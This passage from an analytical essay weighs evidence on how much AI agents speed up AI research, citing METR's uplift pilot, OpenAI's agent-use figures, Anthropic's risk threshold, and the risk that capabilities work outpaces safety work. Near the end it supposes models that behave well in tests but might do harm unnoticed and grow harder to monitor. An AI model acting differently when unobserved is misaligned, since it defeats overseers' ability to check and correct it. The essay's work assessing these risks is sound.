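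The squaring is the least certain step. If labour counted for 70% of research and computing power for 30%, tripling the pace would take 4.8 times as much labour, and up to 21% of the work could remain at its old speed. Cotra notes that a tenfold gain is close to the roughly 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff informally report, but such reports are weak support. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and people struggle to give calibrated answers to such questions.

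### OpenAI's figures on agent use

OpenAI publishes more about research activity than about research progress. By mid-August, the median researcher by agent use was using more than $600 of agent computing a day at customer prices, and the top tenth more than $7,000. In November, Udinmwen reported bills of up to $23,000 a day. Each active experimenter ran more experiments in August than in any month since tracking began in January 2025, but OpenAI cautions that its computing power had also grown significantly. Researchers ask one another for technical help less often, and one team has stopped holding help sessions.

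These figures show that agents do much of the work and, in particular, remove many small delays. They are little evidence of how much faster good results arrive, and OpenAI itself says that data on the amount of code is easy to gather but hard to interpret. The company says that people still set priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the text its agents produced, but that fraction would be small in any case, since a decision may take one page and the resulting code thousands of lines. A company might also leave such decisions to people, however able its agents are, because it wants someone to be accountable for them.

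OpenAI says it now has an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, and it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Kahn describes the latter as a system that could set its own research questions. If so, OpenAI's targets suggest that it expects the necessary improvement in judgement to take roughly 18 months.

### METR's uplift pilot

Experiments could settle some of this, but they have become hard to run. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why METR stopped comparing developers with and without AI. An earlier METR study found that AI tools made experienced developers 20% slower in early 2025. In the follow-up, many developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, so the study probably missed the developers AI helped most. METR also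 couldn't reliably time developers who ran several agents at once.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a pilot that avoids both problems. All participants had AI and worked on the same task, speeding up a script that fine-tunes a model. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and allowed eight hours of active human time. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

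Random assignment makes this better evidence than a staff survey, but this is a small trial of a method. It compares two models, so it doesn't show how much either helps compared with no AI. The goal, reducing the script's running time, was also clear. Participants made some tactical choices about which optimisation to try next, but METR had already decided what was worth improving.

An advantage of this size might barely shorten a whole project. In the ten-week example, agents had already cut the automated part to 0.7 weeks, so making that part another 1.8 times as fast would shorten the project only from 3.7 weeks to 3.4. A useful follow-up would give participants several problems, let them choose which to work on, and have independent experts judge how valuable the results were. If Fable 5's advantage shrank, that would suggest choosing had become the bottleneck.

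### Consequences for safety

A company can move much faster well before AI research is fully automated if people supply the judgement. METR criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking this possibility. Weak judgement is still sometimes a reason to think a model safe, since a model that can't choose good research questions can't take over research. METR (2026) judged in September that Claude Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step up from Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks but was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

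Anthropic's safety policy now has a threshold for AI speeding up progress. According to Cotra's summary, Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and AI plausibly accounts for the increase. In a securities filing from early November, quoted by Cotra, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks the company has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed their early warning threshold.

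Unevenness also makes a model's average score a poor guide to its dangers. Suppose one model scores three standard deviations above human experts at breaking into computers and half a standard deviation below them in four other areas. Its average is 0.2, the same as that of a model that scores 0.2 in all five areas, but the second model is much less useful to a criminal. The jaggedness index is 1.4 for the first model and 0 for the second, but the first would also get 1.4 if its one strength were translating poetry. Morris and colleagues accept that a single number loses this detail, and they warn that dangerous strengths can emerge while other abilities lag.

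GPT-6 Astra may be a real case of strong problem-solving alongside weaker judgement. It is the first model that OpenAI has rated a "critical" cybersecurity risk, according to Kahn, yet at the time OpenAI's researchers were still complaining about agents' research judgement. A model can be good at hacking without good research judgement because breaking into a system is largely a problem-solving task. The attacker has a fixed goal and learns at once whether an attempt has worked.

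A high average score can also overstate how well a model does real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the organisation's standard for an employee, not even the two that lead its capabilities index.

Perhaps the most serious worry is that AI will speed up some kinds of research much more than others. A lab can easily check whether a new training method raises a benchmark score. It is much harder to check whether a model that behaves well in tests would also behave well when it had a chance to do harm unnoticed. If agents make 90% of the first kind of research ten times as fast but only 50% of the second, then in one year the lab would do 5.3 years' worth of work on making models more capable and 1.8 years' worth on making sure they are safe.

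Those shares are invented, and the real division is less clear because some safety research has good measures and some capabilities research depends on taste. OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher could also be an automated safety researcher, but says it can't assume safety will keep pace and that more capable systems can become harder to monitor. The best model did little better than chance on the proposals in *TASTE*, which were all about AI safety, so for now people probably have to do much of the choosing in this field.

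Labs could compensate by moving people and computing power to the research that agents speed up least. They may be tempted to do the opposite, because agents produce visible results fastest where results are easy to check. Labs can shift computing power quickly. In August, after new security rules restricted work on OpenAI's Astra, the model's share of the chips used for certain training work fell by 59% in a week, and other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Bot Mutiny reports that the company dropped that check midway through the assessment, before METR had reached a conclusion.
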